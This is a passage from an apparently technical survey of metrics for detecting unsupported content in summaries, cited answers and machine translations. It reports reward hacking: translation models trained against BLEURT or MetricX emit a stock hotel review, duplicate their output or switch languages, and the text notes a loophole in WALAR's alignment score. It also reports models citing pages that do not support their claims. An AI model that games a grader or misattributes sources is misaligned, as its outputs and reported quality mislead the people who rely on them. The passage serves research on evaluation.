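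The main cause is that questions repeat errors from the summary. To check the phrase "the bridge" in Output B, a generator might write "What was built in 1962 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day?" The source doesn't answer this question, so the metric flags "the bridge", which is one of the few correct parts of the sentence. On unfaithful XSum summaries in CLIFF, 93% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one addition, compared with 45% for QuestEval, which writes shorter questions.

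Short questions can be ambiguous, though. One summary correctly reported heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but the question "Where was there heavy rain?" could also be answered with Norfolk or Lincolnshire, which the article also mentioned. Kamoi and colleagues then replaced QAFactEval's question generator with people, who wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. No fixed question length improved the results. Choosing the best question for each phrase helped, but this required already knowing where the errors were.

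Inherited errors distort the score for a whole summary less, because they occur only in summaries that already contain an error. A false flag on "the bridge" still moves the score in the right direction. A developer could therefore use the average to compare outputs, but shouldn't automatically delete every phrase whose question fails.

Whole-summary scores may still miss small improvements. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, QuestEval's scores did not increase meaningfully when people corrected the errors in inconsistent summaries. One possible reason is that a small correction affects only a few questions, and half of QuestEval's score depends on how well the summary covers the source. Adding an irrelevant source sentence to a summary raised the trained metrics' scores but not QuestEval's.

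### Language models as question writers

Newer metrics can use one general language model for several of these steps. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes/no questions from a summary and answer them from both the summary and the article. This avoids the matching problem, because the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown". For Output B, the model could write the question "Was the bridge built before 1970?" The answer is "yes" from the output and "unknown" from the notice, which the metric counts as a hallucination. A "yes" from one text and a "no" from the other would indicate a contradiction.

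The prompts needed many revisions. The model tended to write only questions with the answer "yes", and often copied example questions from the prompt even when they were unrelated to the summary. Gilhuly and Shahzad solved the first problem by having the model write an answer key alongside the questions. They also use the key to test the metric, by measuring how often the model's later answers from the summary match the key.

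*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) used language models to choose the expected answers in medical summaries for lay readers. These summaries often explain terms that the scientific abstract doesn't define. In the paper's data, 44% of 2,740 sentences were such explanations, and about two thirds of those had no matching sentence in the abstract.

PlainQAFact therefore searches medical reference works as well as the abstract for answers to questions about explanations. It outperformed QAFactEval, SummaC and AlignScore at separating accurate summaries from versions with false statements. But it measures the factuality of explanations, so a correct definition gets a high score even if it comes from outside the abstract.

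A simpler option is to use the same questions for every summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a checklist that covers whether the summary contains claims the source doesn't explicitly support. This avoids question-generation errors, but it is essentially an LLM judge with a detailed prompt.

### Cost and accuracy compared with entailment

The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes question-answering metrics as easier to interpret than entailment metrics but computationally intensive. QAGS generates 100 candidate questions per summary, keeps 20, and then answers each one from both the source and the summary. Reducing the 20 questions to five lowered its correlation with human ratings on CNN/DailyMail from 0.55 to 0.42. QuestEval was less sensitive to reduced computation. Its average correlation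 fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 when it generated one version of each question instead of 20.

QAFactEval uses three models with about 1.1 billion parameters in total to write questions, answer them and compare the answers. The best entailment metric in the same study used one model with 355 million parameters and reached a balanced accuracy of 75.7%, about two points lower than QAFactEval. Parameter counts only roughly indicate how much computation a metric needs, since an entailment metric may have to compare every output sentence with every source sentence.

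Language models make the software simpler but not necessarily cheaper to run. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that LLM judges agree well with people but add a cost for every query. The yes/no method needs one call to write the questions, one to answer them from the summary, and one to answer them from the source, while a direct judge can assess the summary in a single call.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment metrics for future systems. They argue that a long question containing most of a sentence, together with its answer, works much like an entailment test but adds a step that can go wrong. The two approaches can still complement each other. Fabbri and colleagues combined QAFactEval with SummaC and tuned the combination on human labels, which raised balanced accuracy to 79.5%. That gain requires running both metrics and having labeled examples for each dataset.

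## Attribution and claim-by-claim metrics

Attribution metrics check whether a source supports each piece of an output. They can therefore show where a problem is, while a single score for the whole output may show only that one exists. Developers use them mainly for systems that cite documents, but they also work for a summary of one text.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if a typical reader would accept it with "according to the source" in front. For example, "According to the notice, repairs to the bridge will take about two weeks" passes, but "According to the notice, the bridge was built in 1962" fails because the notice doesn't give the year, even if the city's records do.

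The statement must first make sense by itself. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." An annotator reads this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and then checks the source. The source gives only his date of birth and the album's release date, but the annotator may calculate his age from them, so the reply passes.

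Some inferences are harder to judge because they need outside knowledge. For example, a source might give the running times of three films, and an output might state the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. To check the total, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Even so, trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement when judging chatbot answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

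AIS measures faithfulness to a source. Rashkin and colleagues treat the source's quality, including whether it is right, as a separate question.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into automatic metrics for the ALCE benchmark. A system receives a question, retrieves 100-word passages and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them. The large NLI model from *TRUE* then replaces the human reader.

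- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, entail. A sentence without a citation counts as a failure.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation fails if its sentence fails on recall. It also fails if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations are enough without it.

The table applies both metrics to Output B, the three-sentence bridge summary whose last sentence adds the construction date and the traffic figure.

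| Citations in Output B | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences cite the notice | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The last sentence has no citation | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| All cite the notice, and the first also cites a bus timetable | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| The last sentence cites city records that give both facts | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Removing the misleading citation raises precision to 100%, although the text still contains both additions, so recall is more useful for detecting them. But recall also reaches 100% once the last sentence cites another document that supports it. Accepting that support is reasonable for a research assistant but wrong for a summary of the notice, so a developer who wants to measure faithfulness to one text has to rule out citations to anything else.

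Gao and colleagues found that the NLI model agreed with people's judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Part of the difference arises because people gave credit to a citation that supported part of a sentence, while the NLI model detects only full support.

Agreement between the metric and human judges also weakens when a developer uses the metric to choose outputs. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one dataset, the automatic recall score rose by 8.6 points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On another, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9.

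An answer can also score almost perfectly by copying the first retrieved passage and citing it. ALCE therefore measures fluency and correctness as well.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Citation recall scores each sentence as a whole, which hides partial support. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. Under citation recall, a sentence with four correct facts and one wrong date gets the same failing score as a fully invented sentence.

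Claim-by-claim metrics split the text further. Most follow these steps:

1. Extract short claims from each sentence.
2. Make each claim self-contained, for example by replacing "it" with "the Harbour Bridge".
3. Find evidence for the claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Report claim precision, the share of claims with support, along with the number of supported claims.

With the notice as evidence, Output B has a claim precision of 3/5, or 60%. Output A, which lacks Output B's last sentence, scores 3/3. The number of supported claims also matters, because a model can raise its precision by writing less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that one correct fact and 50 correct facts both give a perfect score.

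The three best-known metrics of this kind are FActScore, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*. They differ in which claims they check and where the evidence comes from:

| Metric | Claims | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All | A chosen source, normally Wikipedia | Claim precision |
| SAFE | All, except those it judges not worth checking | Google Search | F1@K |
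| VeriScore | Only verifiable ones | Up to ten Google results per claim | F1@K |

FActScore is the simplest of these metrics. Min and colleagues had human annotators check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, and 58.3% of the facts ChatGPT wrote were supported. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built automatic checkers. When ChatGPT checked biographies by an older model, InstructGPT, from memory, it rated 82.1% of the facts as supported, compared with 42.5% for the human annotators. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%.

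SAFE extended the approach beyond biographies. According to Bang and colleagues, its original version used GPT-3.5 with Google Search. It also introduced the score F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here T is the number of claims, S is the number with support, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full coverage credit. If no claim has support, the score is zero.

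VeriScore uses the same formula and sets K for each type of task to the median number of facts it extracts from the tested models' answers. It is still used with newer models. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### Checking against the source or the web

SAFE and VeriScore check claims against the web, so they measure factuality. Min and colleagues define FActScore relative to whichever source the user trusts. With Wikipedia as that source, FActScore also measures factuality, but a developer can make it measure faithfulness by replacing Wikipedia with the document that a model was summarizing.

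The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Suppose that K is 4 and that a web search confirms both of Output B's additions:

| Output | Evidence | Precision | Coverage | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Notice or web | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |
| B | Notice only | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| B | Web | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Output A scores higher when the notice is the evidence, but Output B scores higher with web search because its additions bring the number of supported claims above K. A web-based metric can therefore reward true additions rather than just overlook them.

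Even the choice between two broad reference sources affects the results. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia retriever. The number of supported claims correlated with the original at 0.93, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training a model to be more factual. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. They also note that none of the three metrics requires a supported claim to be relevant to the request.

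For unsupported additions, it helps to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it neither confirms nor contradicts. VeriScore combines the two, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels them "refute" and "not enough info", which correspond to an NLI model's "contradiction" and "neutral". Output B's construction date would get the label "not enough info".

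### Real pages that don't support the sentence

A citation alone is little evidence that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues studied biographies written by Perplexity AI, which searches the web and cites pages, and found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

More recent systems cite pages that exist and are usually on the right topic, but the pages often don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. The researchers then retrieved each cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether it was relevant and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The table includes six of the models.

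| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant, so a metric that checked only those two things would have missed the decline.

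The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

Other evaluations give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and scoring differed, so none of these numbers is a general error rate for citations.

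### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a sentence even though the model didn't use the cited document to write it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization, where the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to match. They use the term "citation faithfulness" only when the document influenced the answer, which is stricter than requiring only that the document support it.

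The researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, on questions people had asked Google. First the model wrote a cited answer. The researchers then took a short phrase from that answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources. If it repeated the phrase and cited the altered document, the researchers took this as a sign that it was matching words.

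| Document with the planted phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document judged relevant but not cited before | 57% |
| Document cited before for something else | 55% |

These rates come from planted text, so they don't measure how often post-rationalization happens in ordinary use. The altered documents also contained the phrase, and many were on the right subject, so citing one was sometimes reasonable.

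A metric that compares a finished sentence with its cited passage cannot detect post-rationalization when the passage happens to support the sentence, because the output is the same whether or not the model relied on the passage. Detecting it requires changing the documents and running the model again, as in the *MedAgent-R1* experiment that replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text.

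Often, though, the passage doesn't support the sentence, and citation recall falls. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one dataset, these answers were nearly as correct as answers written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). Many of the sentences were accurate, so a factuality metric would have accepted them, but they resembled nothing in the retrieved passages.

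### Errors in extracting claims

A claim-by-claim metric can distort a text when splitting it into claims, before checking any of them. Song and colleagues give examples from both older metrics. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which a checker can't verify without knowing who "he" is. SAFE turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world".

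Overlapping claims distort the score. If an extractor also extracted "The bridge is a bridge" and "The bridge carries vehicles" from Output B's last sentence, and a lenient judge accepted both, claim precision would rise from 60% to 71% without any change to the text.

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to choose between lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, based on which had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The annotators chose SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments. This comparison left out SAFE's final step, which drops claims not worth checking, but Song and colleagues report that this step also removes some verifiable claims.

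Splitting a sentence can also lose the link between its parts. For example, the notice supports both halves of "Buses are using North Road because inspectors found a cracked beam on the Harbour Bridge" and makes the connection plausible, but it doesn't give a reason for the buses' route. An extractor that drops "because" would therefore miss a small addition. VeriScore preserves such links by keeping more of the sentence together, but this produces longer claims, which are harder to verify. Its claims from answers to how and why questions averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's claims from biographies.

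### Claims that the metric never checks

VeriScore is designed to skip opinions, advice and fiction. It extracted an average of 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence from stories, compared with 2.31 from continuations of nonfiction books. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so the metric checked about one claim per story.

For most factual writing, this filter prevents absurd results, such as treating a figure of speech as a false claim, as FActScore and SAFE might. But it might also exclude vague additions. "The bridge is an important route for commuters" isn't in the notice, but an extractor might skip it as an opinion. A model that replaced invented dates with vague praise would then score better while still adding unsupported content.

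### Evidence that the search doesn't find

A claim can also fail because the checker didn't find the right text. Song and colleagues had people verify 320 claims using only the results that VeriScore retrieved:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Results neither support nor contradict part of the claim | 40% |
| Results conflict | 2.2% |

Nearly all of the claims without support were therefore undecided. One model wrote that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but the search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. VeriScore counts the claim as unsupported whether it is true or invented.

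Human checkers can miss evidence too. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts that their annotators had labeled unsupported and found that three labels were wrong, typically because the information was on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own.

Retrieval is less of a problem when the source is one short document, because the judge can read all of it. With a short source like the bridge notice, the metric should flag undecided claims. Retrieval becomes a problem again with a long report or a large collection. In ALCE, the five best-matching passages contained only 56.8% of the answers on one dataset.

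### Low recall without additions

Citation recall can also fall because citations are missing or misplaced, even if the source supports the text. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, Llama-3.1-70B's answers on ALCE had a citation recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%. When the researchers removed the citations and had a smaller model add new ones to the otherwise unchanged answers, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%.

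Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, separate the two problems in deep-research systems. These systems divide the work among several models, called agents. Some search and take notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. An LLM judge compares each sentence with what the agent had received and puts errors into four groups:

- Hallucination: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
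- Uncited input reliance: the input supports it, but only with text that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited input supports it, but the sentence has no citation.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence leaves out some of the citations it needs.

Among the errors in a report, only hallucinations are unsupported additions. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, but only about 31% of those were hallucinations. A developer who treated every citation recall failure in those reports as an unsupported addition would greatly overcount the additions.

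Agents that summarized one document at a time made far fewer errors. In the three systems tested, the judge found errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of these agents' output. AI-Q's summaries of all the documents from a search had errors in 62.0% of sentences. The systems used models of different strengths, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, also makes mistakes. Choosing from six labels for each of 50 sentences, it matched people 76% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the final human labels was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. The simpler yes-or-no decision isn't easy either. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, AttributionBench, on which even a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task scored only about 80%.

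### Counting and locating additions

Despite these errors, a list of failed claims includes information that an average leaves out. Suppose training made the model write twice as much as in Output B, producing six supported claims and four unsupported ones. Precision would stay at 60%, but the number of unsupported additions would double. *FLAME* found a similar pattern on one of its test sets.

A count of unsupported facts can be fairly accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, provided the errors go in both directions. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a checker built on a smaller model, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts. The smaller checker's errors largely canceled out. Its estimates were within 1.4 points of the human result for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but off by 9.9 points for Perplexity AI. A change in the generator's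 style could therefore look like a change in the number of additions, so a developer would need to have people recheck a sample from time to time.

Checking each claim separately also shows where failures occur. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were supported less often than those near the beginning, which a single score would not have shown. A developer can also sort the failed claims into dates, figures and causes to see which kind is becoming more common. For Output B, the failed claims would be the construction date and the traffic figure, and a developer could delete them to test whether the training grader rewarded them.

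## Additions in machine translation

A summary leaves out most of its source, and a lay summary may explain terms that the source does not explain. A translation, however, should convey everything in the source sentence and nothing else, so almost every word should correspond to something in the source. If the first sentence of the bridge notice were translated into German as "Die 1962 gebaute Hafenbrücke wurde am Montag gesperrt", nothing in the English would correspond to "1962 gebaute" ("built in 1962").

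The words of a translation don't correspond exactly to those of its source. Russian has no articles, so an English translation has to add them. Translators also sometimes spell out what the source only implies, for example by replacing an abbreviation with the full name. This practice, known as explicitation, adds only what the source supports, but a metric that counts unmatched words may still penalize it.

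### Additions and hallucinations

Evaluators often label translation errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which defines an addition as text in the translation that isn't present in the source (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022, *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*). MQM uses "overtranslation" only for wording that is too specific, such as translating "car" as "sports car", but some papers on reinforcement learning use the word for added content. Human evaluations have found additions less often than omissions.

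Hallucination is a narrower category. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines it as content completely unrelated to the input. Professional translators annotated outputs from NLLB-200, a multilingual model, in 18 translation directions. They classified hallucinations by whether they affected one or two words, at least three words, or nearly the whole sentence.

One source sentence in their data is about a hockey player who had two goals and two assists in a win over Atlanta. In the Chinese translation, the player received two awards in the Atlanta game, "but he did not receive any awards". The annotators marked the last clause as a partial hallucination. In another case, a German fragment about verified documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." This is a full hallucination, sometimes called a detached one because it has no connection to the source.

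The HalOmi annotators marked a wrong word as a hallucination, rather than a mistranslation, only if no source word was related to it in meaning or could plausibly have led to it. A plausible elaboration of the source might therefore not count as a hallucination, so a detector that does well on HalOmi may still miss the kind of addition that a grader is most likely to reward.

### Finding additions without a reference

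Some detectors need only the source and the translation. Cross-lingual similarity models such as LaBSE turn sentences in different languages into vectors, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. A detached translation should get a low similarity score. A short addition to a long sentence probably changes the vector much less.

Other detectors use the translation model's internal workings. ALTI estimates how much each output word depended on the source. If the source's average contribution is low, the model may have been continuing its own text instead of translating. A simpler method, Seq-Logprob, uses the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words it produced.

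Dale and colleagues measured how often detectors ranked a more severe hallucination above a less severe one, where guessing would score about 0.5. The best score was 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for those with little, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba. An entailment model that worked well for the first group scored close to chance for the second. Seq-Logprob was the most stable across languages. BLASER-QE, which uses a multilingual sentence encoder trained to predict similarity in meaning, matched the best methods in the first group and outperformed them in the second.

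These results come from a model that wasn't trained against a grader. If a grader rewards an addition, training should raise the probability the generator assigns to it. Seq-Logprob could then miss the additions that training encouraged.

Vamvas and Sennrich try to locate the added words with a method called contrastive conditioning. To check a German translation of an English sentence, it works backwards:

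1. Delete a phrase from the German translation, such as "1962 gebaute".
2. Use a German-to-English model to calculate how probable the original English sentence is, given the shortened German.
3. Compare this with the probability given the full German translation.
4. If the shortened version makes the English more probable, flag the deleted phrase as a possible addition.

In symbols, with X as the source, Y as the translation and s as the deleted phrase, the method flags s when

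$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid Y\setminus s,\,x_{<i})\;>\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid Y,\,x_{<i})$$

The method needs no examples of errors for training, but it was much less precise for additions than for omissions, which it finds by deleting phrases from the source. The table compares its results with human raters' labels.

| Translation direction | Error | Flagged sentences with the error | Sentences with the error that it flagged |
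|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Addition | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| English to German | Omission | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Chinese to English | Addition | 1.7% | 40.6% |
| Chinese to English | Omission | 25.8% | 62.0% |

When linguists examined the highlighted phrases themselves, only 2.3% of those in German and 1.2% of those in English were additions. Differences in sentence structure between the languages contributed to the false alarms. A classifier trained on artificial additions did well on artificial test data but found fewer than 5% of real additions.

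Precision was low partly because additions were rare. If additions became ten times as common and the method's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 4.0% to nearly 30%. Contrastive conditioning might therefore be more useful for a translation model that has learned to add content than for an ordinary one.

Word alignment, which matches the words of a translation with those of the source, can also reveal content without a counterpart. *OTTAWA* (2024) presents an aligner designed to detect hallucinations and omissions. Question-answering metrics can also work across languages if the answering model handles both. As with summaries, the questions have to come from the output to catch additions.

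### How translation metrics score additions

Developers usually evaluate translation systems with general quality metrics instead of these detectors. Many are neural models trained to predict human ratings, including BLEURT, Google's MetricX and the COMET family. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference translation. Quality estimation models, such as COMETKiwi, need only the source and the translation. MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a reference.

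A single added word can strongly affect a metric's score. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, give an example that adds the word "good" to a sentence about Latin American musical elements. BERTScore, which compares texts by the meanings of their words, rated the two versions as similar to each other, but the sentence's BERTScore against the reference fell by 0.40 standard deviations after the addition.

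Across several kinds of edits, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET scores often fell more than human ratings did. However, Huang and Baldwin searched for edits that caused large drops, and did not report insertions separately.

MetricX can also be too lenient. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) collected over-translations that MetricX scored well with only the source for comparison. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

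| Content of the source | Content of the addition | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor discovered a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in South Africa | It resists most conventional antibiotics and needs specific drugs | −3.11 |
| The company Ring began when its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage | The company's main business was attracting customers with doorbells | −3.70 |
| Workers have to obey their superiors without question | They may not arbitrarily change instructions or refuse to carry them out | −0.29 |

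The tuberculosis addition is broadly true, while the one about Ring is invented. The third stretches "without question" into two specific prohibitions, yet the translation still gets an almost perfect score. These examples show that MetricX can give a good score to a translation with additions, but not that additions improve the score, because there are no scores for the same translations without the added text.

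Liu and colleagues' main example comes closer to a comparison. The source describes the shared goal of USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee (USOC), which is to make sport safe for athletes. One Chinese translation adds that athletes can then focus on training and competition without worrying about safety. Another lacks this clause. MetricX preferred the translation with the addition, while xCOMET preferred the other:

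| Translation | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| With the added clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Without the clause, but written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |

The second output is a poor control because it contains the whole translation twice. Liu and colleagues found that repetition can raise these metrics' scores, since a metric that accepts references may treat the second copy as a reference. The second output also has other errors, such as calling USA Gymnastics a general sports association. The 0.86-point difference on MetricX therefore can't be attributed to the added clause. Deleting the clause from the first translation and rescoring it would be a cleaner test.

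### Sentences that score well for any source

Training a translation model against a metric can reveal weaknesses in the metric that ordinary translations don't. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained small translation models on human translations. They then used Minimum Risk Training, which generates several candidate translations for each sentence and makes those with better metric scores more probable. They repeated this step with different metrics.

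An English-to-German model trained to maximize its BLEURT score began to produce nearly the same German hotel review for many unrelated sentences. The two most common versions appeared 1,075 times in its translations of a 3,003-sentence test set. BLEURT gave one of them 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while the word-overlap metric BLEU fell to zero.

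The hotel review is an extreme case of detached hallucination. BLEURT doesn't use the source, but that alone doesn't explain the failure, because the review didn't match the reference either. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data and suggest that these made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's high scores then reinforced those sentences.

Training to maximize BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, produced outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Another version of the metric measures only how well the translation predicts the reference. Its weakness was closer to ordinary additions, because certain phrases could follow a correct translation without lowering the score.

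Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the BLEURT reward with either continued imitation of human translations or a second metric such as BERTScore. Adding a second metric eliminated the repeated sentences. These experiments used small models and an older training method, but like the earlier run in which "..." spread through translations, they show how poorly a metric's score can reflect translation quality.

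### WALAR's repair

A quality estimation model lets developers train on untranslated text, which is useful for languages with few translations. Liu and colleagues tried this by training models with GRPO, using MetricX as the reward. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to write every translation twice. The larger LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca learned to write in the wrong language 92% of the time.

Their method, WALAR, adds a language check and a word-alignment score to the reward:

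$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\text{qe}}+20\,r_{\text{wa}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r_qe is the MetricX score and r_wa is the alignment score. The language check uses MaskLID to find and mask fragments in another language, then GlotLID to identify the language of the rest. Without the masking, a model could raise its alignment score by leaving words untranslated, because words copied from the source align perfectly with it.

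The next table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and translations in the wrong language get the minimum xCOMET score here. Both scores are averages over translations from a set of representative languages into many others.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
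| MetricX | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

When the reward combined MetricX with the language check, xCOMET rose but spBLEU fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to over-translation. Adding the alignment score brought the average length close to the human references' 62.0 tokens and raised spBLEU by almost six points, while xCOMET fell slightly. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen the reward without the alignment score.

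The starting model's translations were already too long, and training with the language check shortened them slightly, so these figures don't show that training against MetricX made additions more common. Average length also doesn't separate invented content from repetition or wordiness. The clearest reward hacking in this experiment is the switch to the wrong language. For over-translation, the results mainly show that MetricX did not correct an existing problem and that the alignment score helped.

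WALAR also improved translations according to other judges. Gemini 3 Flash, which compared translations with references, gave an average of 67.0 out of 100 after training, up from 57.3. Native speakers compared the trained model with the starting model on two language pairs:

| Language pair | WALAR better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
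| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The speakers judged overall quality and didn't count additions. They also didn't compare WALAR with the version without the alignment score, so their preferences can't show how much that score contributed.

### What the alignment score penalizes

WALAR calculates the alignment score with BGE-M3, a multilingual model that represents each word in context as a vector. It then compares every source word with every word in the translation. Two words form a pair if their similarity, after scaling against the other possible matches, exceeds 0.001 in both directions.

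If the source has m words, the translation has n words and there are A pairs, then

$$P=\frac{A}{n},\qquad R=\frac{A}{m},\qquad r_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Added words without a match lower the precision P, and omitted source words lower the recall R. The table applies the formula to hypothetical translations of a ten-word source. The last column shows the score multiplied by 20, its weight in the reward.

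| Translation | Pairs | Precision | Recall | Score | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, each with one match | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| The same, plus a two-word explanation without a match | 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 18.2 |
| The same ten words, plus five added words without a match | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| The same ten words, plus five added words that each match a source word | 15 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 24.0 |

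The fifteen-word translation with unmatched additions loses four points. To outweigh that penalty, the additions would have to improve its MetricX score by more than four points, but the difference in the gymnastics example was only 0.86.

The last row shows a possible loophole. The published formula doesn't limit a word to one pair, so an addition that repeats ideas from the source could raise the score. The clause in the gymnastics example mentions athletes and safety, which are both in the source. The trained model's translations were only about 5% longer than the references, though, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this much.

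Legitimate explicitation, or spelling out what the source leaves implicit, loses reward when the added words have no match in the source. Translating "the Bundesrat" as "the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house" may help the reader, but the unmatched words lower the reward just as invented ones would. Expanding an abbreviation is less likely to lower the reward if the model matches the full name to the abbreviation.

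Words that the target language requires, such as English articles, are less of a problem because GRPO compares several translations of the same sentence, and all of them need roughly the same articles. The penalty mainly affects optional explanations that only some of the translations include. A developer who wants such explanations would need to exempt them from the penalty or give the alignment score less weight.

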